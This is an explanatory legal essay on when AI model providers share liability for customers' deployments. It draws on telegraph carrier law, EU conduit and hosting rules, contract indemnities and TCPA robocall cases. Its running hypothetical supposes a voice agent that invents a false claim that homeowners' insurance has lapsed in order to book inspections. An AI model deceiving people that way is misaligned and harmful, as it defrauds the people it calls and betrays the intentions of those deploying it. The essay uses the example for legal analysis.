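# How closely a model provider can be involved in a customer's deployment before sharing responsibility

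## Who does what in an AI deployment

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Other businesses use those models to answer customers, sort documents, write code or make phone calls. When such a system harms someone, the business that deployed it is the obvious one to hold responsible. Whether the model provider is also responsible depends a good deal on what it did besides supplying the model.

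Courts dealt with similar questions long before AI. A telephone company is not normally responsible for what callers say over its lines, because it is a neutral conduit that passes on what others send without choosing, changing or taking part in it. A supplier that helps plan a fraud can be held responsible for it. Most suppliers fall between these two cases, and judges have developed separate tests for phone platforms, websites, parts makers and the vendors that employers hire. Few AI cases have reached a final judgment, so much of the law has to come from these older fields.

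### The parties, and an example

The provider makes a model and supplies it to others. The customer is the business that puts the model to use in its own product or operations; statutes often call it the deployer. The result is a deployment, meaning a model at work in a particular setting, with its instructions, data, tools and users. An end user is someone who works with that system, such as a shopper typing into a store's chat window. The injured third party suffers the harm without having agreed to anything with the provider. One person can be both end user and victim, as when a chatbot misleads the shopper. (The EU's AI Act uses "provider" more broadly. A business that has an AI system built and markets it under its own name is a provider too, even if the model inside came from someone else.)

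Suppose a roofing firm in an American town buys access to a provider's model after a hailstorm and uses it to build a voice agent, a program that phones people and talks with them. The firm also buys a list of homeowners' numbers, and nobody on the list has agreed to automated calls. The firm's manager writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and tells the agent to book as many free roof inspections as it can. Over two weeks the agent phones several thousand homes and falsely tells some homeowners that their insurance has lapsed, though it has no access to insurance records. Some who believe it pay for repairs that their insurer would have covered, and others buy a second policy they do not need. The provider supplied the model and its standard voice tools on the terms it offers everyone. It did not write the prompt, pick the numbers or listen to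 the calls.

The manager may have put the lie in the prompt because frightened people book inspections. Or the agent may have made it up to win bookings, without anyone wanting it to. Both deployments are harmful, but only the second is misaligned, meaning that the model acts against what the provider and customer intended. The homeowners lose the same money either way, though their legal position may differ quite a lot.

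### From bare access to running the system

The provider in this example does very little, but providers can do much more. The table below lists the forms of involvement roughly from least to most.

| Form | What the provider does | What stays with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare access | Answers the customer's requests through a programming interface (API) and sends a bill | The purpose, instructions, data and audience |
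| Standard tools | Adds ready-made parts, such as synthetic voices, that are the same for everyone | Which tools to use, and for what |
| Monitoring | Scans traffic for breaches of its rules and can suspend an account | Everything within the rules |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves | The aim, and usually the choice of examples |
| Writing prompts | Drafts or edits the system prompt | The aim, and approval of the text |
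| Embedded engineers | Sends employees to design and build the system inside the customer's organisation | The business goal and the final approval |
| Planning a campaign | Helps to choose whom to contact, when, and with what message | The budget and the decision to launch |
| Running the deployment | Operates the system from day to day and delivers results | Little beyond hiring the provider and paying it |

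The order is only rough because it combines how much the provider knows about a particular customer's use with how much it shapes that use, and one can be high while the other is low. A provider can learn a great deal by monitoring a deployment it didn't help design. With self-service fine-tuning, it can shape the customer's use while knowing little about it. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider's machines train the model on them, and no employee of the provider reads the file. Some legal tests depend mainly on knowledge and others mainly on conduct, so the same provider can look remote under one test and close under another.

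Provider involvement has also fallen in some respects. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), developers once had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022. Two weeks later it stopped requiring registration and switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. In that respect, OpenAI knew more about each customer's plans in early 2022 than it does now. It still does some case-by-case review, and may exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions after looking at the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. A provider that has approved a specific use this way can hardly claim later that it had no idea what the customer was doing.

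### Engineers inside the customer's business

The industry calls an engineer embedded with a customer a "forward deployed engineer". The role comes from the data-analysis company Palantir. Until 2016, Palantir had more forward deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz (2025) in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* These engineers alternate between the customer's teams and the supplier's own product teams.

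In May 2026 the two best-known model makers each announced a company built around this kind of work. OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion of initial investment, and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, which would bring in about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. OpenAI says a typical engagement starts with a diagnosis of where AI could create the most value. The customer's leaders and the engineers then select a few workflows, and the engineers work inside the organisation to "design, build, test, and deploy production systems", connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools, controls and business processes. On this description, the provider's side does most of the technical work and helps choose which parts of the business the model will take over.

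Anthropic had announced its own venture a week earlier, with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) reported about $1.5 billion in committed capital. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), Anthropic engineers will work with the new firm's team to build custom systems for mid-sized companies and support them over the long term. Anthropic gives the example of a network of physician practices, where engineers would work with clinicians to build tools for documentation, medical coding and prior authorisations (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment). Mistakes in such a system could affect patients who have never heard of Anthropic. In July the venture was named Ode with Anthropic. Hellman & Friedman (2026) described it as a standalone company whose core consists of Anthropic engineers and the team of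 Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May.

The growth has continued. By July OpenAI's deployment arm had agreed to buy a second firm, which took it to hundreds of embedded engineers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has announced a $1 billion investment in a unit that is to embed thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*

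In one early engagement, an OpenAI engineer helped the Spanish bank BBVA build a tool for analysing credit risk (Zhao Ying 2026, relaying The Wall Street Journal for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn). The bank's team had already worked on it alone for months. The engineer brought a new design, which included a set of AI agents that check the output of other agents, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. Engagements last from months to years, with one to five engineers in a team. BBVA is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it is not a neutral source on the programme's success. But the account shows an employee of the provider supplying the architecture of a system that helps a bank judge credit risk.

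These announcements are partly advertising, and they describe what the companies intend to sell. They also concern a small minority of customers. OpenAI says more than a million businesses use its products. If it had 500 embedded engineers and each worked alone with one customer, they would reach about one in two thousand of those businesses. Most customers still get only access, standard tools and some monitoring. The deeper engagements are probably more important than their small share of customers would imply, because they concentrate on what both companies call a customer's most important work.

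### The vocabulary of liability

Direct liability means being liable for one's own wrongdoing. If a provider knew that its voice model generated made-up facts about people and released it without warning buyers, the provider might face a claim for its own negligence, regardless of what the roofing firm did.

Secondary liability is liability for taking part in someone else's wrong. The homeowners would first have to prove that the roofing firm defrauded them and then that the provider took part, typically by knowingly giving substantial help. Proving the firm's fraud is difficult in the misaligned version of the case, because fraud generally requires a person who knows that a statement is false or does not care whether it is true. If nobody at the firm knew of the line about lapsed insurance, there may be no fraud for the provider to have assisted. The agent cannot count as the person who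 committed it, because software is not a legal person. The homeowners would then need a claim such as negligence, which does not require intent to deceive.

Vicarious liability depends on a party's relationship to the wrongdoer, so an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work even if it did nothing wrong itself. Some lawyers, particularly in copyright, treat this as a kind of secondary liability. The first question about embedded engineers is therefore who employs them. Owning a company does not by itself make the owner liable for that company's wrongs, so it could matter that Ode is a standalone company and that the OpenAI Deployment Company is a separate one under OpenAI's control. Yet Anthropic's own staff work alongside Ode's, and Zhao reports that OpenAI is lending some of its in-house engineers to the Deployment Company. When one employer lends a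 worker to another, courts generally look at which of them had the right to control the work in question. That would be hard to decide for an engineer who takes instructions from the lab, the services firm and the customer in the same week.

An immunity is a rule that shields a defendant from a claim even if the claim would otherwise succeed. The best-known American example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply. When a provider has no immunity, the plaintiff must still prove every part of the wrong, and the provider may well have done nothing unlawful.

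When two defendants are liable for the same injury, the traditional rule of joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the whole sum from either of them. The defendant who pays can then seek the other's share. Suppose the homeowners together win $300,000, and the jury puts 80% of the fault on the roofing firm and 20% on the provider. The homeowners could collect all $300,000 from the provider, which could then try to recover $240,000 from the firm. Many American states have limited this rule. In California, for instance, defendants in a negligence case are jointly liable for economic losses such as repair bills, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and distress.

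Much of what courts have said about AI providers so far comes from rulings on motions to dismiss, which are easy to read too much into. In an American civil case, a defendant can file this motion at the outset to ask the judge to throw the case out. The judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009), those facts must also make a federal claim plausible, not merely conceivable. If the homeowners alleged that the provider's engineers wrote the lie into the prompt, the judge would assume at this stage that the engineers had done so.

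A judge who refuses to dismiss a case decides only that this kind of claim can go forward on the kind of facts alleged. The judge has not decided that those facts are true or that the defendant is liable, and other trial judges need not follow the ruling. The parties then exchange evidence, and the judge may still end the case before trial if the evidence is too weak. The ruling still matters in practice, because it gives the plaintiffs access to internal messages and often pushes the defendant to settle, which leaves the legal question open. A dismissal can also be narrow, as when a judge finds only that the complaint left out a necessary fact and lets the plaintiffs try again.

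### What the contract moves, and whom it binds

Providers and customers usually try to settle in advance who will bear such costs. They rely mainly on usage policies, which forbid certain uses; indemnities, in which one side promises to pay if outsiders bring certain claims against the other; and caps on what each side can owe the other.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose, including whether a person should review them first. Anthropic promises to defend customers only against third parties' intellectual property claims. The customer promises to defend Anthropic against claims related to the customer's inputs, its data or any use that breaches Anthropic's usage policy. Neither promise applies to the extent that the claim arises from the protected party's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach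 of the agreement. Apart from these indemnities, neither side can owe the other more than the previous twelve months' fees.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement is broadly similar but wider in that the customer must cover claims related to its own applications, whether or not it broke any rule. That version also has a twelve-month cap, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such documents, a newer version from January 2026 keeps a twelve-month cap.

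If the roofing manager wrote the lie into the prompt, the contract strongly supports holding the roofing firm responsible. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require customers who use its tool for creating synthetic voices to disclose that the speech comes from an AI, and give them no indemnity for that tool.

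If the agent made up the line by itself, the two contracts could lead to different results. Under OpenAI's wording, the claim relates to the firm's application, so the firm pays. Under Anthropic's, the firm could argue that it broke no rule and supplied nothing false, while Anthropic could reply that the claim relates to the firm's prompt, which is an input. That reply would be weaker if an Anthropic engineer had written the prompt. Deeper engagements are likely to have their own contracts, and buyers have begun to prepare for them. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, offers model clauses drafted from the buyer's side, in which a customer's system prompts and fine-tuning count as customisations that the customer owns. But a customer does not become responsible for the mistakes of a prompt's author just by owning the prompt.

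Large buyers can get better terms than a small business such as a roofing firm is likely to get. In the version of its agreement approved for United States government buyers in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the requirement that the customer indemnify it. It also agreed that the liability cap would not cover fraud, or injury or death caused by its own negligence.

None of these clauses reduces what the homeowners can claim. They signed nothing, and a contract does not normally bind people who are not parties to it, as the Supreme Court observed in EEOC v. Waffle House (2002). An end user who has clicked to accept a website's terms may be in a weaker position, for example because those terms send disputes to arbitration. In the example of the $300,000 judgment, if the firm had paid the provider $20,000 in fees over the past year, the cap would be $20,000. The homeowners could still collect the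 full $300,000 from the provider wherever joint liability applies. An indemnity might then let the provider recover all of it from the firm, including the $60,000 that reflects the provider's own share of the fault. The cap would not limit this recovery, because it does not apply to indemnities.

Even between the two companies, this has limits. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and it treats a contract that exempts someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury as against public policy. The homeowners can also use the contract as evidence. A clause that lets the provider monitor use and suspend accounts shows what the provider was able to find out and stop. An indemnity also depends on the ability of the company that gave it to pay. If the roofing firm goes bankrupt, the provider has a valid claim for $300,000 but can't collect it.

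## What makes a carrier neutral

Telephone companies are excused from responsibility for what they carry because they act as neutral conduits. This excuse predates the telephone, and it came with duties that AI companies do not have.

### Telegraph and telephone companies

American law treated telegraph companies as common carriers, meaning businesses that must carry for anyone who pays. Statutes required them to send every message in the order received, for a reasonable charge. In *Nye v. Western Union* (1900), the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Minnesota said that no telegraph company could censor messages for their content or purpose. States enforced the duty with penalties. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Franklin* (1914), a customer had tried to telegraph a complaint about a company agent to one of the company's officers. The office refused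 to send it, and Western Union had to pay a penalty.

It would be unfair to require a company to carry every message and also hold it responsible for their contents. Checking the messages was also impractical. In 1936 an unidentified person gave a Western Union office in Boston a 1,461-word message attacking Thomas O'Brien, a candidate for the Senate and the vice-presidency. A clerk could hardly have established which parts were true before sending it. O'Brien sued for libel, the jury found for the company, and the First Circuit upheld the result in *O'Brien v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1940).

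The telegraph companies' excuse had limits, partly because their clerks read what they sent. The Minnesota court thought a company had the right and the duty to refuse a message that was obscene or clearly libellous on its face. The Fifth Circuit was stricter. It said in Western Union v. Cashman (1906) that a company had no right to transmit libellous messages at all and was liable for what its agents did in the course of its business.

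Telephone companies came closer to being fully excused, because their employees don't normally hear the calls. In Anderson v. New York Telephone Co. (1974), a subscriber used leased equipment to play callers recorded attacks on a bishop. The bishop complained to the company, which left the line connected. New York's highest court held that the company had not published the recordings, even though it knew about them. A concurring judge compared the company to a firm that leases out typewriters or photocopiers.

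Neither kind of carrier was excused for its own mistakes. In *Abraham and Others v. Western Union Tel. Co* (1885), the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Oregon said that a telegraph company did not guarantee error-free messages, but had to pay for losses caused by its own negligence in sending or delivering them. So a company that might owe nothing for delivering a customer's false message could still owe substantial damages for negligently garbling an honest order.

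### Conduits and hosts in EU law

The European Union has written the conditions down more exactly. Its law would not govern a roofing firm's calls to American homes, but it is useful for testing whether a service is neutral. Under Article 4 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a service that transmits information over a network, or gives access to one, is a "mere conduit". It is not liable for the information if it does not:

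- start the transmission,
- select the receiver, or
- select or modify the information.

The information must also come from a user of the service. The Act's preamble allows technical changes that leave the information intact, so compressing a phone call does not count as modifying it.

Under Article 4, an internet access company keeps its protection even after someone tells it that a subscriber is sending unlawful material, although a court can still order the company to stop an infringement. According to the preamble, the company loses the protection if it deliberately collaborates with a user in illegal activity.

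Article 6 covers hosting, which means storing information at a user's request, as a video platform or an online marketplace does. A host can look at what it stores and take it down, so it is protected only if it has no actual knowledge of the illegal content, or if it acts quickly to remove it or block access once it does. In a claim for damages, awareness of facts that made the illegality apparent also counts as knowledge.

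Both articles grant immunity, so a service that falls outside them is not automatically liable, as the law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*.

### When help to a user ends neutrality

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has spent more than fifteen years working out how much a host can do for its users before it stops being neutral. The test comes from its *Google Adwords* (2010) judgment, usually called Google France. Google had let advertisers of imitation goods buy Louis Vuitton's trade marks as search keywords, together with words such as "copy". The court asked whether Google's conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew about nor controlled the data it stored. Google could charge for the service, set the terms and give its clients general information without losing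 its neutrality, but any role in drafting the advertisements or choosing the keywords would be relevant. The court left the French courts to apply the test to the facts. In a 2014 ruling reported in CMS's *Google saga*, the Paris Court of Appeal found that the advertising service was passive.

L'Oréal v eBay (2011) concerned sellers who infringed L'Oréal's trade marks on eBay's marketplace. The CJEU held that eBay did not lose its exemption from liability merely by storing the sellers' offers, setting the terms and getting paid. But if eBay helped a seller by optimising the presentation of particular offers or promoting them, it took an active role and lost the exemption for those offers. A marketplace that gives a few sellers this help can still be neutral towards the rest.

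In 2026 the court made the test harder to pass. One case concerned Coyote, a driving app whose users report roadside checks. Its algorithm combined the reports, dropped unconfirmed ones and sent the resulting traffic information to other drivers (law firm De Bandt, *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*). According to the CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), an operator controls information if its algorithm determines whether, how and in what order of priority that information goes out, even if the operator doesn't know its content. The rule applies only if the algorithm serves the interest of the operator or its service, and sorting and indexing are still neutral. The court left it to the French judges to decide whether Coyote was still neutral. The court's adviser had gone further in a non-binding opinion, summarised in the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar* (2025).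 He thought Coyote was not a host at all, because it turned users' data into "a new information layer".

A month after the Coyote judgment, the court considered a €750,000 fine that Italy's communications regulator had imposed on Google over YouTube videos promoting gambling. Google had agreed to share advertising revenue with the videos' creator after reviewing the channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions. According to the CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026), such a review gives the operator specific knowledge of the essential content and ends its neutrality. Under the full judgment, which the German legal site kanzlei.biz (2026) reproduces, either knowledge or control is enough to end neutrality. It does not matter whether people or software carry out the review. But a platform that comes across one illegal video by chance, or learns of it from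 a complaint, can still be neutral. The Italian court must now apply this to the facts. Both 2026 judgments interpret the directive that the Digital Services Act replaced, but the Act uses almost the same language about knowledge and control.

Some people describe Russmedia, a judgment of December 2025, as the end of protection for hosts. Someone had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), Russmedia was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser was the person shown or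 had that person's explicit consent. The hosting exemption could not release it from those duties.

The Russmedia ruling did not change the active-role test. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that the exemption still covers other claims over unlawful content. The law firm VISCHER, in *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025), also thinks the more dramatic reading rests on a misunderstanding. But under the ruling, a host can now owe data-protection duties before anyone complains. One reason the court gave was that Russmedia's terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass on users' content for its own purposes. A model provider in the EU that kept recordings of a customer's calls for its own purposes would probably have such duties too, even if it was otherwise neutral.

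### The argument that a model provider is a conduit

Lawyers often compare a neutral platform to a pipe, whose owner is not responsible for the water that other people send through it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) uses the comparison to discuss platforms that add generative AI, and says that courts have yet to settle what happens when the owner adds water of its own. (That article is about Section 230.) Applied to a company that sells access to a model, the argument for neutrality would go like this:

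1. The provider serves every customer on the same terms.
2. The customer decides what to use the model for.
3. The provider does not choose what the model says in the customer's deployment.
4. So the provider merely carries the customer's communications, and should not be liable for them.

Most customers do get equal terms. The roofing firm in the running example got the same model, voice tools and contract as everyone else. But the provider isn't obliged to offer equal terms. American law puts it under no general duty to serve everyone, and the provider's usage policies exclude whole categories of use. Providers also make exceptions, as OpenAI did when it gave United States government buyers a better contract. If telegraph companies were excused in return for their duty to carry, a model provider is asking for the same excuse without accepting that duty. This objection has less force in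 the EU, because Article 4 contains no duty to serve.

Special treatment can also give the provider knowledge. OpenAI may exempt a partner from some of its restrictions after reviewing the proposed use. That review is similar to Google's review of the gambling channel, except that Google looked at existing videos and OpenAI would be looking at a plan.

The roofing firm also decided how the model was used, since it picked the homeowners, wrote the prompt and launched the calls. This part of the argument is mostly right when the provider supplies only bare access and standard tools, but it becomes weaker as the provider does more. A general guide to writing prompts is like the general information that Google could give its advertisers. If the provider's engineer rewrites the firm's prompt so that more homeowners agree to an inspection, that looks much more like drafting an advertisement or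 optimising a seller's offer.

Even if the customer does make all these decisions, the supplier is not necessarily a carrier. The buyer of a ladder decides where to put it, yet the manufacturer can be liable if a rung breaks. Toolmakers have their own defences, which do not depend on having carried somebody else's message.

The claim that the provider does not choose the content is the weakest of the three, because the model composes the words. If the firm's manager had written a fixed script and bought software to read it aloud, the software would have changed the message's form but not its content. But if a voice agent working from the manager's 200-word prompt made 3,000 calls and spoke 300 words in each, it would produce 900,000 words, nearly all of which the manager never wrote or saw. Those words are hard to fit into Article 4, which protects a service only for information that a user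 provides and the service does not select or modify. The Act's preamble also excludes information that comes from the service itself.

The best reply is that the output follows the customer's instructions. The provider's staff neither choose nor hear what the agent says to a particular homeowner. The model processes the prompt automatically, much as Google's software processed advertisers' keywords, and a different prompt would have produced different calls. On this view, the customer is the author of the calls and the model is an elaborate tool for producing them.

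This reply works fairly well if the manager told the agent to say that people's insurance had lapsed. The lie then came from the customer, and the model determined only its wording and timing. The same is true of a model that faithfully translates a customer's letter. But the telegraph cases leave some doubt. The agent had no access to insurance records, so an instruction to tell strangers that their cover had lapsed was suspicious in itself. A telegraph clerk who read something that plainly wrongful might have had to refuse it. The provider would answer that none of its employees read the prompt.

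The reply is much less convincing if the agent made up the lie. The manager asked for as many inspections as possible, which an honest agent could also have tried to achieve. The instruction didn't say how to persuade people, and how the model did so depended on its training, for which the provider was responsible. The nearest telegraph case is then the garbled message, where the carrier was liable for its own negligence. The Coyote judgment also makes it difficult to rely on automation alone, since an operator can exercise control through rules it built into an algorithm in advance. A provider could object that Coyote concerns algorithms that serve the operator's own interest, whereas the agent was working for the roofing firm. The distinction is fair, but it only helps a service that stores or passes on what its users supply, and the manager didn't supply the lie.

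### Treating customers alike without being neutral about content

A telegraph company served everyone alike largely by sending whatever they wrote, so it was neutral both between customers and towards content. A model provider can be neutral between customers without being neutral towards content. It can give every business the same model at the same price, but the provider's training has shaped what that model will refuse, how cautious it is and what it does when instructions are vague. Similarly, a newspaper sells the same edition to every reader at the same price and can still be liable for a libel it prints.

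Removing the model's refusals would not make the provider neutral, because the model would still compose the words. The model would also probably do more harm. Refusing some requests doesn't disqualify the provider, since telegraph companies could turn away a plainly libellous message and remain common carriers.

A provider can treat its customers equally without being neutral towards content, but equal treatment doesn't entitle it to a conduit's excuse. Equal treatment is more useful to a provider accused of joining in a customer's fraud. If the roofing firm got only what every other customer gets, that is some evidence that the provider had no part in the firm's plan. Equal treatment doesn't help against a claim that the model was defective. If the agent invented the lapsed insurance because of how the provider trained it, other firms with similar prompts have probably bought an agent with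 the same tendency.

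## When a calling platform counts as the caller

A company that loses the conduit's excuse is liable for a phone call only if it also broke a law, which in the United States is often the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The TCPA forbids anyone to "initiate" a call to a home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed beforehand. A parallel provision forbids anyone to "make" such a call to a mobile phone. Some calls are exempt, including some political calls to home lines. The recipient can claim $500 for each unlawful call, and a judge can triple that if the caller acted knowingly or wilfully.

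The roofing firm's calls almost certainly broke this law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, declared in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, and none of the homeowners had agreed to automated calls. If the agent made 3,000 calls, the damages would be $1.5 million, or $4.5 million if the judge tripled them. The homeowners wouldn't have to prove the lie about their insurance, or work out whether the manager or the model came up with it, because the calls would have been unlawful even if the agent had been honest. Whether the deployment was misaligned therefore hardly matters for this claim, but the homeowners must show who placed the calls.

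### From fax broadcasters to "so involved"

The FCC first dealt with this problem with faxes. The TCPA also restricts unsolicited advertisements by fax, and many businesses used to pay a "fax broadcaster" to send theirs in bulk. Under the FCC's rule, a broadcaster is liable if it is highly involved in the unlawful faxing, or has actual notice of it, and fails to take steps to prevent it. Supplying the fax numbers or deciding what the advertisement said was a sign of high involvement. A broadcaster that only sent what its clients gave it, with no notice that the faxes were unlawful, was normally not liable.

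Phone calls were harder, because neither the Act nor the FCC's rules define "make" or "initiate". In a 2013 ruling about DISH Network, a satellite television company that sold its service partly through outside telemarketers, the FCC said that a person initiates a call by taking the steps necessary to physically place it. Someone with only a minor role in the chain of events generally does not. A seller like DISH therefore doesn't usually initiate its telemarketers' calls, although it can be vicariously liable for them if the telemarketers are its agents. But a seller could still count as initiating a specific call if it is closely involved in it, for example by giving the telemarketer "specific and comprehensive instructions as to timing and the manner of the call".

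Two years later the FCC (2015) applied this idea to the software companies in the middle. Its involvement test looks at all the circumstances of a call and asks who took the steps to physically place it. It then asks whether anyone else was "so involved" in the call that, given what the Act is for, the law should treat that person as the caller too. In Cunningham v. Montes (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Opinion and Order* drew seven factors from the FCC's ruling:

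- how far the company controls the message
- how far it controls the timing or the start of the call
- how far it controls who receives the call
- whether its service only reacts, placing calls in the way the customer has arranged
- whether it wilfully enables fraudulent spoofing, which means displaying a false number to the person called
- whether it helps telemarketers to hide their number
- whether it knowingly lets customers use its platform for unlawful purposes

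The list is open-ended and the factors have no fixed weights. The FCC applied them in ruling on three phone apps that sent text messages, which it treats as calls.

| App and message | Who chose the recipients and the moment | Who wrote the text | Did the FCC treat the app as the caller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouMail: automatic replies to people who leave a voicemail | The user chose which callers would get a reply | Mostly the user, though YouMail added a link with opt-out instructions | No |
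| TextMe: invitations to join the app | The user pressed a button to invite friends, picked the contacts and pressed another to send | TextMe | No |
| Glide: invitations to join the app | Glide's software, which texted every contact unless the user opted out | Glide | Yes |

TextMe and Glide both wrote the text of their invitations, so that doesn't explain why the FCC ruled differently on them. The FCC called TextMe's control of the content a reason for concern, but thought the user's choices effectively programmed the dialling system. The ruling against Glide covers only the version in the table, which a man who was suing Glide had described to the FCC. Glide said its users decided whether to send invitations and to whom, and could now edit the text.

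The FCC similarly treated the person who supplies the number and controls a collect call's content as the caller, rather than the company that connects the call.

These apps served individuals, and the National Law Review pointed out that the FCC hadn't said what would happen if the "user" were a corporation sending automatic replies in bulk. A voice agent that phones everyone who fills in a form on a company's website would raise that question.

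### Platforms that did more than carry calls

Dialing Services offered software for sending recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. FCC staff found that it had made more than 4.7 million calls to mobile phones without consent in three months of 2012, and they issued a formal warning in March 2013. According to Inside Privacy, they found another 184 unlawful calls in May. The company answered that it was only a platform, since its customers entered the numbers and started the calls. The FCC still fined it $2,880,000 in 2017, roughly $16,000 for each unlawful call after the warning.

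Kelley Drye's *Enforcement Action in Focus* lists the FCC's three reasons. Dialing Services offered features for hiding or falsifying the displayed number, it helped customers structure their messages, and it had specific notice that they were using its service unlawfully. The FCC's chairman put the most weight on the help with messages. Pai (2017) argued in *Statement of Chairman Ajit Pai* that the company helped its clients conceal their true intentions and so made illegal campaigns more effective. The company's contracts made customers responsible for obeying the TCPA, but the FCC held that the company had its own duty to get consent, even from people who had never heard of it.

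The evidence was weaker than the size of the penalty suggests. Dialing Services contested every factual finding, and the vote was two to one. The dissenting commissioner, Michael O'Rielly, pointed out that none of the calls under investigation had displayed a false number. He also thought the FCC should have pursued the businesses behind the calls, and should hold a platform liable only if it clearly intended to break the law. His point about the displayed number seems right to the extent that the test concerns involvement in a specific call, because a feature that nobody used for those calls is weak evidence of who placed them.

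The judge in Montes distinguished more carefully between ordinary service and involvement in the calls. Michael Montes ran a one-man business that gave customers access to another company's automatic dialler. Craig Cunningham sued him under the Act over calls from several of those customers. Montes had set up their accounts, recorded training videos and answered about a dozen support calls a day. Customers couldn't have made so many calls without a service like his. The judge thought none of this helped Cunningham, because it showed only a telemarketing platform operating normally, and such platforms have lawful uses.

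But for some customers Montes had done "all the legwork": he loaded the phone numbers and the recording, then pressed start. He had sometimes written the script too. He claimed he did this only for political clients, but when lawyers asked about scripts for commercial ones, he said "I might have". The Wisconsin court held that a jury could treat him as the caller on this evidence. It refused to end the case before trial, but it did not find him liable.

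There was also evidence that Montes knew about the unlawful calls. He had blocked calls to four states after learning of regulators' actions, Cunningham's lawsuits and a judgment against him, but he did nothing to make sure his customers obeyed the law elsewhere. The judge saw the blocking as a sign of that knowledge and as control over whom his customers called. It would presumably have looked better if Montes had blocked unlawful calls everywhere, not only where someone had complained.

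Montes also invoked Section 230. The judge thought it probably didn't apply, because the TCPA protects people from the intrusion of a call, whatever the call says. He borrowed another court's comparison with a neighbour who sues a newspaper carrier for throwing papers noisily at a door early in the morning, a claim that has nothing to do with what the papers say.

Notice of fraudulent calls can expose a company to liability even if it had no part in the script or the call list. Smartbiz Telecom let other companies' calls pass through its network. Florida's attorney general sued, alleging that Smartbiz had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls and kept connecting such calls for profit. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) quotes the ruling. The judge also mentioned that the calls would not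 have connected without Smartbiz, but the same kind of dependence made no difference in Montes, so the notices were probably the deciding factor.

In Hurley v. Messer (2018), two internet phone companies, Callcentric and RingCentral, argued that they were just a conduit. The judge let the claim proceed because the plaintiff alleged that they knew about the illegal calls, had the right to control them and allowed them anyway. Nobody has settled how much notice is enough to make a company responsible. The FCC said in 2015 that continuing after a warning from its staff could be a sign of active participation, so even one warning may count against a company.

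### The fake Biden calls

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered the phone and heard a voice that sounded like President Biden's telling them to "save" their vote for the November election. Several people and companies had helped make those calls happen.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, planned the scheme. According to Perkins Coie (2024), he said his client, Congressman Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, did not know about it. Kramer supplied the script and chose the number that would appear on people's phones. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people would be more likely to answer it, and he picked one belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former leader of the state's Democratic Party, without asking her.

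Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, made the recording (Silicon Republic, *Mastermind behind AI Biden robocalls fined $6m*, 2024). It took publicly available software and $150 (Starks, *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, 2024).

Kramer then arranged for Voice Broadcasting, a company that runs calling campaigns, to send the recording to about 25,000 numbers on the Sunday evening. Voice Broadcasting suggested adding a sentence at the end, in a different voice, telling people to press two or call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls, and Kramer agreed. The company used the services and equipment of an affiliate, Life Corporation, and according to the FCC it had initiated 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m.

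Life routed some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, a carrier, which put them onto the public telephone network. American carriers are supposed to vouch for a caller's right to use the number displayed. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating without establishing any link between the caller and Sullivan's number. The FCC's notice to Lingo also put the number of calls that went through Lingo at 9,581, while the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit put it at 13,235.

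The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo settled for $1 million after the FCC proposed a $2 million fine. Neither case tested who counts as the caller. As Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out, the FCC didn't accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA and relied instead on separate rules about caller ID.

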